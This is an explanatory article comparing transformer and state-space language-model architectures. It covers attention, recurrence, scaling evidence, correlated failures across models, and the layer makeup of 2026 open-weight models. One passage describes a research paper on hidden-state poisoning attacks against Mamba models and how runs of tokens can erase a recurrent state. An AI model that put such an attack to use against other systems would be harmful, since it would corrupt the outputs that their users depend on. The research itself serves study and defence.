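# Why language models share the transformer architecture, and whether they share its weaknesses

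## What are transformers and state-space models, and when is a failure shared?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Nearly all the leading ones share the same design, the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for machine translation. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the industry standard, even though the paper develops a rival design, the state-space model. Mamba is the best-known family of state-space models. Hybrid models contain both transformer and state-space layers.

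A model's architecture is the layout of its computation, as distinct from its training data and everything else that goes into the model. If most models share one architecture, a fault in it could appear in most models at once. But a weakness in an architecture doesn't necessarily make all the models built on it fail at the same moments. Simultaneous failures can also occur in models with different architectures.

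### Tokens, layers and the training objective

Both designs work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words or fragments. A tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) used 256,000 when they trained both designs at the chip maker NVIDIA for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, 512 numbers long in the original transformer and 4,096 in NVIDIA's, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. One part of a layer moves information between positions in the text. Another part, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token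 in the vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Training uses the same prediction. The loss for a token $x_i$ that follows the text $x_{<i}$ is $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the true token a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over trillions of tokens. Transformers and state-space models share all of this, but differ in the part of the layer that moves information between positions.

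### Attention and the key-value cache

In a transformer that part is attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack these, one row per position, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $QK^{\top}$ is a score for how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave training with almost no signal to learn from. A mask then sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that no token draws on text after it. Softmax exponentiates each score in a row and divides by the row's total, which gives nonnegative weights that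 add up to 1.

In the three-token sequence "Anna", "says", "she", with $d = 4$, the query of "she" might score 4 against the key of "Anna", 0 against that of "says" and 2 against its own. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which normalize to weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output at "she" is 0.67 times the value of "Anna", plus 0.09 times that of "says", plus 0.24 times its own. Each layer of a real transformer runs many such operations, called "heads", side by side, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

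When the model goes on to a fourth token, the keys and values of the first three stay the same, because the mask prevents them from depending on later text. Serving software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its size for the dimensions of Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. At 32,000 tokens, the cache for one attention layer takes 512 MiB if each head has its own keys and values. If heads share them, as in many current models, it takes 128 MiB, but this still doubles when the text doubles. The total computation grows faster, with the square of the text's length, because each new token must be compared with all the earlier ones.

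### A memory of fixed size

A state-space model does without the store. It reads the text in order and carries forward a hidden state, a block of numbers whose size never changes:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The input at position $t$ is $x_t$, the hidden state after that position is $h_t$, and the output is $y_t$. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ sets how the new token enters it, and $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of alternatives to attention, notes that this form comes from control theory.

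In earlier models of this type, $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same at every position, and Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, identified this as the reason they did poorly on text. A layer with fixed matrices cannot keep a name while discarding a filler word. Mamba computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token. The step size sets $A_t$ through $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned negative quantity. If $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, and a step size of 3 keeps 5%. Gu and Dao tested this on a task that requires copying scattered tokens and skipping the filler between them. A layer with fixed matrices got 18.3% right, and the same layer with input-dependent matrices got 97.0%.

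On "Anna says she", starting from an empty state, the recurrence gives

$$h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3.$$

"Anna" reaches "she" only through $A_2$ and $A_3$. If "says" gets a large step size, most of the name is lost from that layer's state, and nothing later in the text can restore it. Under attention, other tokens can reduce the weight on "Anna", but its key and value stay in the cache, where a later query can still access them.

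Transformers and state-space models have similar algebra. Multiplying $h_3$ by $C_3$ gives a weighted sum over the tokens so far, in which, as Lahoti and colleagues point out, $C$ acts as the query, $B$ as the key and $x$ as the value. The difference is the softmax in attention. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) shows that softmax attention can also be written as a recurrence, but only if the hidden state has infinitely many dimensions. The states used in practice are small. For example, the state of one layer of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design related to Mamba, takes up 1.05 MiB in Merrill and colleagues' hybrid, however long the text gets.

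Linear attention replaces the softmax with a function that splits into a query part and a key part, so the whole past can be compressed into a fixed-size state. RWKV, a recurrent network derived from another approximation of attention, also needs only constant memory per token. Hybrids combine attention layers and recurrent layers in one stack. Olmo Hybrid, for example, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Many large models are also described as mixture-of-experts, a variation that works within either design. It replaces the feed-forward network with a set of them, of which each token uses only a few, and doesn't change how information moves between positions. Jamba, a hybrid from AI21, combines experts, attention and Mamba layers.

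### What else two models can have in common

Architecture is one item on a longer list. Two models can also share:

- Training data. Developers draw on overlapping collections of public text, so a false claim that is common on the web can reach all their models.
- The tokenizer. If a word arrives as a single token, the model gets no separate record of its letters, whatever the layers do afterwards.
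- The training objective, which is next-token prediction for practically every model discussed here.
- Post-training, the later rounds of example answers and ratings that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers who use similar examples and similar ratings can expect similar habits.
- A teacher. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills.
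- Serving software, meaning the code around the model that manages the cache, wraps the user's request in a template, fetches documents and filters the result.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) warns that when a system combines agents on different base models, the agents typically still share a prompt template, an evidence source and much of their training data. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adds exposure to the same benchmarks. Neither paper treats a change of model family as enough to make errors independent.

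Models with different architectures can also share other items on the list. Gu and Dao compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers. Both were trained on the same dataset, with the same tokenizer, for 300 billion tokens. A Mamba and a Pythia of equal size differ mainly in how they move information between positions, so they are otherwise more alike than many pairs of transformers from different companies.

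### Blaming the architecture

An architecture-specific weakness is a failure that follows from one architecture's operations and is absent, or much weaker, in another architecture trained on the same data in the same way. A transformer's failure at a task is therefore evidence against attention only if a model without attention, trained on the same text, does better.

Sometimes a weakness can be derived from an architecture's basic operation. A hidden state of fixed size has a finite number of settings, so beyond some length two different texts must produce the same state, and a state-space model can't then repeat both of them word for word. This argument doesn't apply to a transformer, because its cache grows with the text. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) derives a more specific result from the same recurrence.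 If each token in a run multiplies the old state by at most some constant below 1, what remains of that state shrinks geometrically with the length of the run. With a constant of 0.3, six tokens leave less than a thousandth. Such derivations show what can happen, or what must happen in the limit, but not how often ordinary text causes it or whether training has taught the model to avoid it.

Testing whether a weakness comes from the architecture requires two models that differ only in architecture, and such pairs are rare. Waleffe and colleagues note that comparisons of language models usually change the data, tokenizer and evaluation as well. They held these constant and trained 8-billion-parameter models of each type, but the gap between the models still depended on the length of training. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects,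 with five worked examples in the prompt. After 1.1 trillion training tokens, Mamba-2, a state-space model, scored 29% and the transformer scored 46%. In the runs of 3.5 trillion tokens, the scores were 48.7% and 50.1%. Most of the gap in the shorter runs was due to Mamba-2 learning more slowly, but anyone with only those runs would have reported a large weakness of state-space models.

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, each with about 7 billion parameters, are a newer matched pair. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave both models the same text and subtracted one loss from the other at every token:

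$$\Delta_i = \ell_i^{\text{transformer}} - \ell_i^{\text{hybrid}}$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means the hybrid gave the true token the higher probability. Averaging the gap separately for each kind of token can show where an architecture helps, which a single overall score hides. In prose, the hybrid's lead was 0.038 on content words such as nouns and verbs, or about 4% higher probability, and 0.024 on function words such as "of" and "the". The lead nearly vanished on long repeated phrases, which a model can predict by looking back at the text.

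The two models are closely but not exactly matched. Merrill and colleagues reduced the number of heads from 32 to 30, ended up with slightly more parameters, and doubled the batch size in a late stage of training. The layers they replaced in Olmo 3 were also sliding-window layers, in which a token attends only to the last few thousand positions. The comparison is therefore between recurrence and short-range attention, with both models using full-range attention in the remaining quarter of their layers.

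A matched pair of models is also of little use if one of them can't do the task. Le Mercier and colleagues tested their derivation on Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, which have the same size and training data. But Pythia scored only 0.033 before any attack, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so an attack could hardly lower its score. They added a stronger transformer, SmolLM3-3B, but its training doesn't match Mamba's. Confidence that a weakness is specific to an architecture should be highest when a derivation and a fair comparison agree, and much lower when there is only one of them.

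### When failures coincide

Two transformers from different companies could share a weakness caused by attention and still fail on different inputs. Each might lose track of long chains of instructions one time in twenty, but on different chains, so each could catch most of the other's mistakes. Models with different architectures can also fail together. Mamba, a state-space model, and Pythia, a transformer, might repeat the same false claim because both learned it from the same page.

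Failures are correlated when two or more models fail on the same inputs more often than their separate failure rates would predict. The cause can be anything on the list above, or just that some questions are hard for everyone. Write $F = 1$ when a model fails and $F = 0$ when it doesn't. The chance that two models both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures, a standard identity that *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives for backup systems. If both models fail at the same rate $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, this becomes

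$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

When $\rho$ is positive, it can be pictured as the probability that the models act as one and succeed or fail together. The rest of the time they are independent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) builds this into its model. The result is $\rho p + (1-\rho)p^2$, the same expression.

Suppose two models each fail on 5% of requests, or 500 in 10,000. If their failures are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), both fail on 0.25% of requests, or 25 in 10,000. If $\rho = 0.5$, both fail on about 2.6%, or roughly 260 in 10,000, so adding the second model cuts failures by about half instead of by a factor of twenty. Even a small correlation matters when failures are rare. At $\rho = 0.05$, the joint failure rate is nearly double the rate at $\rho = 0$.

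For larger groups there is a formula from survey statistics, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to panels of language models. It gives the number of independent models that would carry as much information as $N$ correlated ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

The average of $N$ independent verdicts has a variance $N$ times smaller than that of one verdict. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by $1 + (N-1)\rho$, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $N$ divided by this factor. Ten models at $\rho = 0.5$ are equivalent to about 1.8 independent models, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\rho$ when the correlation is positive. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches the same kind of ceiling for models that judge other models' answers. Kohli's nine models, from seven families, were equivalent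 to about 2.2 independent models.

The formula assumes that every pair of models is about equally correlated, which may not be true if a population has several models from one developer and one from another. Kohli checked the formula against a method that doesn't make this assumption and got almost the same number for his panel.

A more serious limitation is that $N_{\text{eff}}$ describes the average verdict, while people may want to know how often every model fails at once. Ten models at $\rho = 0.5$ have an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of about 1.8, and 1.8 independent models, each with a 5% failure rate, would all fail on about 0.4% of requests. But if the correlation comes from a common mode, as in the picture above, all ten fail on 2.5% of requests, and adding an eleventh model would barely lower that rate.

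Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. For example, suppose three models each fail on half of all inputs. If their failures are independent, all three fail on one input in eight. Now suppose the first two remain independent, but the third fails exactly when they are both right or both wrong. Every pair still has a correlation of zero, but all three fail together on one input in four. If the third instead fails exactly when only one of the first two does, the correlations are still zero, but the three never all fail together. Chen proposes directly counting the inputs on which every model is wrong. On one mathematics benchmark, this count was about two and a half times what the pairwise correlations had predicted.

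## Why did the transformer displace earlier designs, and what keeps it in place?

Before 2017, most leading systems for translation and language modeling were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997. Like a state-space model, an LSTM reads a text in order and carries forward a fixed-size memory. Many of these systems already had attention added to them. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) reported that adding attention raised their BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, by 5.0 points. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues created the transformer by removing the recurrence and keeping the attention.

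The transformer may lead because attention is a better operation for language, because it happened to suit the chips of the time, or because it has since attracted so much investment that rivals don't get a fair test. A developer who abandons attention gives up quality if the first explanation is right, but otherwise switching mostly takes engineering and money.

### Training on every position at once

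At position $t$, an LSTM layer multiplies its old memory by a gate:

$$f_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $h_{t-1}$ is the layer's output at the previous position, $W$ and $U$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Because of the term $U h_{t-1}$, the layer can't compute the gate at position 1,000 until it has finished position 999, which has to wait for 998, and so on. A chip that could do thousands of multiplications at once therefore sits idle much of the time. Training on many texts in parallel helps, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long texts fit in a batch.

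Attention has no such term. During training the software already has the whole text, so it can compute every query, key and value together, then get all the scores from a single matrix product. A transformer still generates new text one token at a time. For short texts, attention also takes less arithmetic than recurrence. With $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, the number of operations grows as $n^2 d$ in an attention layer and as $n d^2$ in a recurrent layer. For a 50-token sentence and vectors of length 512, attention therefore needs about a tenth as many operations.

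The 2017 results were strong for their time. The large transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, while the best earlier result was 26.36, from a combined group of convolutional networks. On English to French it scored 41.8, while GNMT, Google's LSTM-based system, had reached 39.92 with about six times the training computation. Training the large transformer took 3.5 days on eight graphics processors (GPUs). The smaller transformer scored 38.1 on English to French, below GNMT.

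Convolutional networks could also be trained in parallel, so parallel training can't be the whole explanation. A convolution only mixes nearby tokens, so a signal between distant words must pass through several layers. In an LSTM, a signal from the first of 1,000 tokens to the last passes through 999 updates, while in a transformer it takes one step. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make long-range connections easier to learn.

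Newer recurrent networks have also solved the problem of parallel training. In Mamba, $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the layer's input at position $t$ and not on its previous state. Writing $b_t$ for $B_t x_t$, two updates in a row merge into one of the same form:

$$h_2 = A_2(A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

A chip can merge all neighboring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 tokens this takes about ten rounds, plus about ten more to fill in the states in between, instead of 1,024 steps. This method fails for an LSTM because its previous output is inside $\sigma$. Parallel training therefore helps explain why the transformer beat the LSTM, but not why the transformer has stayed ahead of Mamba, which appeared in late 2023.

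### Which designs improve fastest with size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found that the loss fell smoothly as the models grew, by about 5% with each doubling of the parameters. They also trained LSTMs on the same data, with the same context length of 1,024 tokens. At equal size, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens. This suggests that the LSTMs' weakness was in using distant text.

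Kaplan and colleagues matched the models by number of parameters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much computation each design needs to reach the same loss. Suppose the loss above some unavoidable floor falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for a transformer trained with computation $C$, and as $C^{-\beta}$ for an LSTM, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$. To get within $\ell$ of the floor, the ratio of the computation they need is

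$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \propto \ell^{-(1/\beta - 1/\alpha)},$$

which grows as $\ell$ shrinks. In other words, the better the model has to be, the worse the LSTM compares. Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9. To get within 3.4 of it, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and to get within 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

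These numbers count arithmetic operations, so they don't include the time an LSTM loses by processing text one token at a time. The transformer therefore had an advantage beyond its better use of parallel chips. Later tuning doesn't explain this advantage either. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without the newer activation functions, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, and its loss fell with computation at almost the same rate as the modern version's.

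The experiments were tiny, though. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, so the factor of 77 depends on extending a fitted line well past the data. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better training settings might narrow the gap. They found little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers.

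*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google, 2022) compared ten designs, using over 100 trained models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. None of the designs was an LSTM or a state-space model. The plain transformer improved fastest with scale, although it wasn't the best at every size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the Evolved Transformer, a variant produced by an automated search, was slightly ahead of it among the smallest models (57.1 to 56.9) but behind among the largest (78.3 to 81.5).

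The Performer, a form of linear attention, did much worse. Going from about 220 million to 740 million parameters improved its pre-training score by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the plain transformer. Today's recurrent designs are related to linear attention, but they may not scale as poorly, since Mamba, for example, has a mechanism for forgetting that the Performer lacked. Tay and colleagues also trained every design with largely the same setup as T5, an existing transformer, so the other designs may not have had their best settings.

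### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker warns that specialized chips make it increasingly costly to pursue other ideas.

The transformer fits this description to some extent. GPUs work best when multiplying large matrices, and attention consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Hardware even influenced which kind of attention the transformer uses. Vaswani and colleagues considered additive attention, in which a small neural network scores each query against each key. It worked better than plain dot products for long vectors and had similar theoretical complexity. They chose dot products anyway, because optimized matrix code made them much faster and more memory-efficient, and added the division by $\sqrt{d}$ to counter their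 weakness on long vectors.

Since then, programmers have adapted attention further to the chips. A simple implementation writes the whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory, and gives the same result. According to Fichtl and colleagues, this made attention two to four times faster than strong earlier implementations, and memory use now grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. A third version, written for one generation of NVIDIA chips, is another 1.5 to 2 times faster. The number of operations still grows with the square of the length, but because of this engineering it becomes a serious problem only with longer texts than before.

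*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that developers will commit further to transformers because the hardware favors them, and neglect designs such as text diffusion that might be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) had already answered Hooker's argument by pointing out that researchers can also influence hardware. Writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet common helps create a market for those chips.

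Mamba complicates the hardware explanation, because its creators designed it for the same chips. One of them, Tri Dao, also led the work on FlashAttention. Mamba-2 reduced $A_t$ to a single number times the identity matrix, so that the GPU's matrix-multiplication units could do most of the computation. Lahoti and colleagues, who include both of Mamba's creators, say this gave up some expressive power in return for simplicity and faster training.

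In experiments at NVIDIA by Waleffe and colleagues, the change to Mamba-2 almost eliminated the hardware penalty in training. The original Mamba trained almost three times more slowly than Mamba-2, so they left it out of their longer runs. It also needed two rounds of communication per layer when they split a layer across several GPUs, while Mamba-2 and the transformer needed one. On 1,024 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers reached 29.9% of the chips' peak speed, compared with 30.7% for the transformer.

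When generating text, by contrast, Mamba leaves most of the chip idle. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that it performs about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory, while matrix multiplication on an H100 can perform about 295. Transformers have a similar problem because they must read their whole cache for every new token. One variant of Mamba-3 uses some of the idle capacity to do up to four times as many operations per token as Mamba-2 in about the same time, and it predicts text better as a result.

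Which design is now faster depends on the length of the text. Lahoti and colleagues timed Mamba-3 against Llama-3.2-1B, a small transformer running on optimized serving software. The transformer read a 2,048-token prompt in about half the time Mamba-3 took. When the models read and generated sequences of 16,384 tokens, Mamba-3 took about a seventh as long as the transformer. The two models aren't an exact match, but small differences in size are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The hardware lottery is a good explanation of why LSTMs were slow to train, but it does little to explain the transformer's continued dominance over Mamba.

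### Recipes, software and the price of a failed run

The transformer stays in place partly because researchers know how to train it. A method can look bad for years because nobody has found the right settings. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD, a simple training algorithm, with batches of more than 128. Researchers had long considered SGD inherently worse than Adam, the usual choice. But Gundlach and colleagues cite another study in which the right settings left only a very small difference between the two. An architecture that few people have tuned could look bad for the same reason.

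Software adds to the transformer's advantage. PagedAttention, for example, divides the key-value cache into pages of fixed size, which wastes less memory and lets a server handle two to four times as much text, according to Fichtl and colleagues. A pure state-space model has no such cache, so it doesn't benefit. The developers of RWKV had to write their own GPU code, and so did Lahoti and colleagues for Mamba-3. Such work mostly has to be done only once, however. Waleffe and colleagues released their training code as part of NVIDIA's public library, so other teams can build on it.

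The price of a failed training run may be a bigger obstacle. A common estimate, which Kaplan and colleagues use, is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens would take 1,024 H100s about a week at the speed NVIDIA measured. A large company can afford that, but the largest models cost far more, and a developer can't be sure from a cheap test how well a new design will work.

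Small tests can mislead in either direction. The Evolved Transformer looked good at small sizes but lost its lead as it grew. Waleffe and colleagues saw the opposite with their hybrid, which trailed the transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, until about 1.5 trillion training tokens and finished 3.5 points ahead after 3.5 trillion. A team that stopped at one trillion might have given up on the better model. Developers can consult years of published scaling results for transformers, so the familiar design is the safer choice even if an alternative is just as good on average.

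This is an argument from incentives, and companies seldom publish the designs they rejected, so it's hard to say how much those incentives matter in practice. There is slight evidence that few developers have risked building a large pure state-space model. *Beyond State Capacity*, an October 2026 study of how Mamba retrieves information, tested two models from 2024: NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral AI.

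### Merit or incumbency?

The transformer seems to have displaced the LSTM mostly on merit. It trained faster on the chips of the time, but it also made better use of distant text and needed fewer operations to reach the same loss.

The case against state-space models is much weaker. The largest controlled comparison is still the one by Waleffe and colleagues, who trained a transformer with 32 layers and 8.5 billion parameters and a Mamba-2 model with 56 layers and 8.2 billion. (A transformer layer here contains both attention and a feed-forward network, so it has about as many parameters as two Mamba layers.) They used the same learning rates, batch sizes and optimizer settings for both, after smaller experiments had suggested that similar values suited the two designs.

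After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was ahead on most of the 12 standard benchmarks, with an average of 54.7 to the transformer's 53.2. It led by 4.4 points on the harder version of ARC, a set of school science questions, and by 1.8 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The transformer led on RACE and SQuAD, two tests of reading comprehension, and on MMLU with worked examples. Nearly a third of Mamba-2's lead in the average came from one test of biomedical questions, so the average slightly overstates its advantage.

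The MMLU comparison also depended on the test's format. In the standard version, the model chooses the letter of one of four answers shown in the prompt. After 1.1 trillion tokens and without worked examples, Mamba-2 scored 28.9% and the transformer 38.3%. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the options from the prompt and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer, Mamba-2 scored 37.7% and the transformer 37.3%. The two models apparently had about the same knowledge, but Mamba-2 hadn't yet learned to connect an answer to its letter.

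Lahoti and colleagues made a newer comparison of smaller models in 2026. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with the same tokenizer and procedure. The table gives average accuracy on standard benchmarks, and its Mamba-3 scores are for the variant that does more operations per token. The 8-billion-parameter models were tested on a different set of benchmarks, so their scores aren't comparable with the others.

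| Parameters | Training tokens | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 100 billion | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.5 | Lahoti and colleagues |
| 440 million | 100 billion | 49.6 | 49.6 | 51.0 | Lahoti and colleagues |
| 880 million | 100 billion | 52.8 | 53.4 | 55.3 | Lahoti and colleagues |
| 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 55.4 | 55.7 | 57.6 | Lahoti and colleagues |
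| 8 billion | 3.5 trillion | 53.2 | 54.7 | – | Waleffe and colleagues |

Mamba-2 and the transformer are practically tied in the smaller runs, where a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance. Mamba-3 has a clearer lead. At 1.5 billion parameters, its perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) on held-out text was 10.24, compared with 10.51 for the transformer, which means it assigned the correct token about 2.6% more probability on average.

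I expect a state-space model to look good in a paper by its inventors, and both of Mamba's creators co-wrote both comparisons. The newer comparison also used only about one two-hundredth of the computation of NVIDIA's long runs, and given the results of Tay and colleagues, a lead at 1.5 billion parameters may not hold at a hundred times that size. Still, the transformer doesn't win on general benchmarks in either comparison, even though developers had been refining it for years.

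The transformer does win when a task depends on retrieving exact details from the prompt, which a fixed-size state may have lost. The 1.5-billion-parameter transformer scored well above the pure Mamba-3 in most of the retrieval tests on real documents. But a model doesn't need attention in every layer to benefit from it. Only four of the 56 layers in NVIDIA's hybrid used attention, yet its benchmark average of 55.8 was higher than either pure model's.

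A hybrid is also easier to adopt than a pure state-space model. Waleffe and colleagues could combine Mamba-2 layers with the attention and feed-forward layers that NVIDIA's library already supported. Lahoti and colleagues, who developed Mamba-3, predict that developers will use recurrent layers like theirs mainly in hybrids.

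## How alike are the leading language models of 2026?

The leading open-weight models of 2026, which anyone can download and inspect, all contain attention layers, but most no longer use attention the way the 2017 transformer did. In some, each token attends to only part of the earlier text, and in others, recurrent layers have replaced most of the attention layers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal much less about their flagship models, so the claim that nearly all leading models are transformers is partly an inference.

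### Counting the layers

Most of the figures in the table come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which describes many recent models in a common format. The others come from developers' own documents: DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

The table covers only layers that move information between positions and leaves out separate feed-forward and expert layers. "Any attention" is the share of these layers that use attention in some form. "Full attention" is the share in which each token attends individually to every token before it.

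| Model | Released | Layers | Any attention | Full attention | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 61 compressed attention | 100% | 0% | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 38 compressed sparse attention, 2 sliding-window | 100% | 0% | DeepSeek-AI |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | 78 sparse attention | 100% | 0% | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 Kimi Delta Attention, 11 sparse attention | 24% | 0% | Raschka |
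| Mistral's trillion-parameter model | October 2026 | 72 sparse attention | 100% | 0% | Raschka |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | 60 sliding-window, 10 full attention | 100% | 14% | Raschka |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 57 sparse attention, 3 full attention | 100% | 5% | Raschka |
| Granite 4.1 30B | April 2026 | 64 full attention | 100% | 100% | Raschka |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 48 Gated DeltaNet, 16 full attention | 25% | 25% | Raschka |
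| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 36 Gated DeltaNet, 12 sparse attention | 25% | 0% | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 full attention | 26% | 26% | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 sparse attention | 26% | 0% | Raschka |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 48 Mamba-2, 12 full attention | 20% | 20% | Raschka |
| Jamba | 2024 | Mamba and attention | some | some | Fichtl and colleagues |

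Kimi Delta Attention is a recurrent layer with a fixed-size memory, so it doesn't count as attention here, despite its name. Xiaomi's MiMo models of September 2026 reuse the text layers of the April versions. GLM-5.4 was so new when Raschka listed it that its developer hadn't announced a license.

Of the 14 models, only IBM's Granite 4.1 has full attention in every layer, and half have no full attention in any layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) still describes its design as a transformer. Hybrids are also labelled loosely. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka treats Kimi Linear, the smaller predecessor of Kimi K3, as a transformer with state-space components, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 as a state-space model with transformer components. Whether "nearly all" leading models are transformers therefore depends on how broadly the term is used, and the layer counts are more informative.

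### What has changed since 2017

*The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, also by Raschka, notes how similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are to GPT-2, from 2019. All three stack attention and feed-forward layers. Most of the changes since 2017 reduce the computing resources needed for long texts or large models.

The first is that attention heads now share keys and values, which shrinks the key-value cache. Granite 4.1 has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. With 128 numbers per key or value and two bytes per number, each layer stores

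$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 4{,}096 \text{ bytes}$$

for every token. Over 64 layers that makes 256 KiB per token, or 32 GiB for a text of the model's maximum length, 131,072 tokens. Without sharing it would be 128 GiB.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, instead saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token. Each head reconstructs its own keys and values from that vector. According to Fichtl and colleagues, the method saves about as much memory as sharing heads and performs better. Kimi K3 uses it in its full-attention layers.

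Position encoding has changed too. Attention by itself takes no account of word order beyond the mask, so the 2017 transformer added a vector for the position to each token's vector at the input. Most later models use rotary positions, which rotate the queries and keys instead. For a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$, with $R_\theta$ a rotation by the angle $\theta$,

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k.$$

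The score depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on where they are in the text. A model applies this to pairs of numbers within each vector, with a different $\theta$ for each pair. Some hybrids, including Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3, have since dropped position encoding from their attention layers, probably because their recurrent layers already process the text in order.

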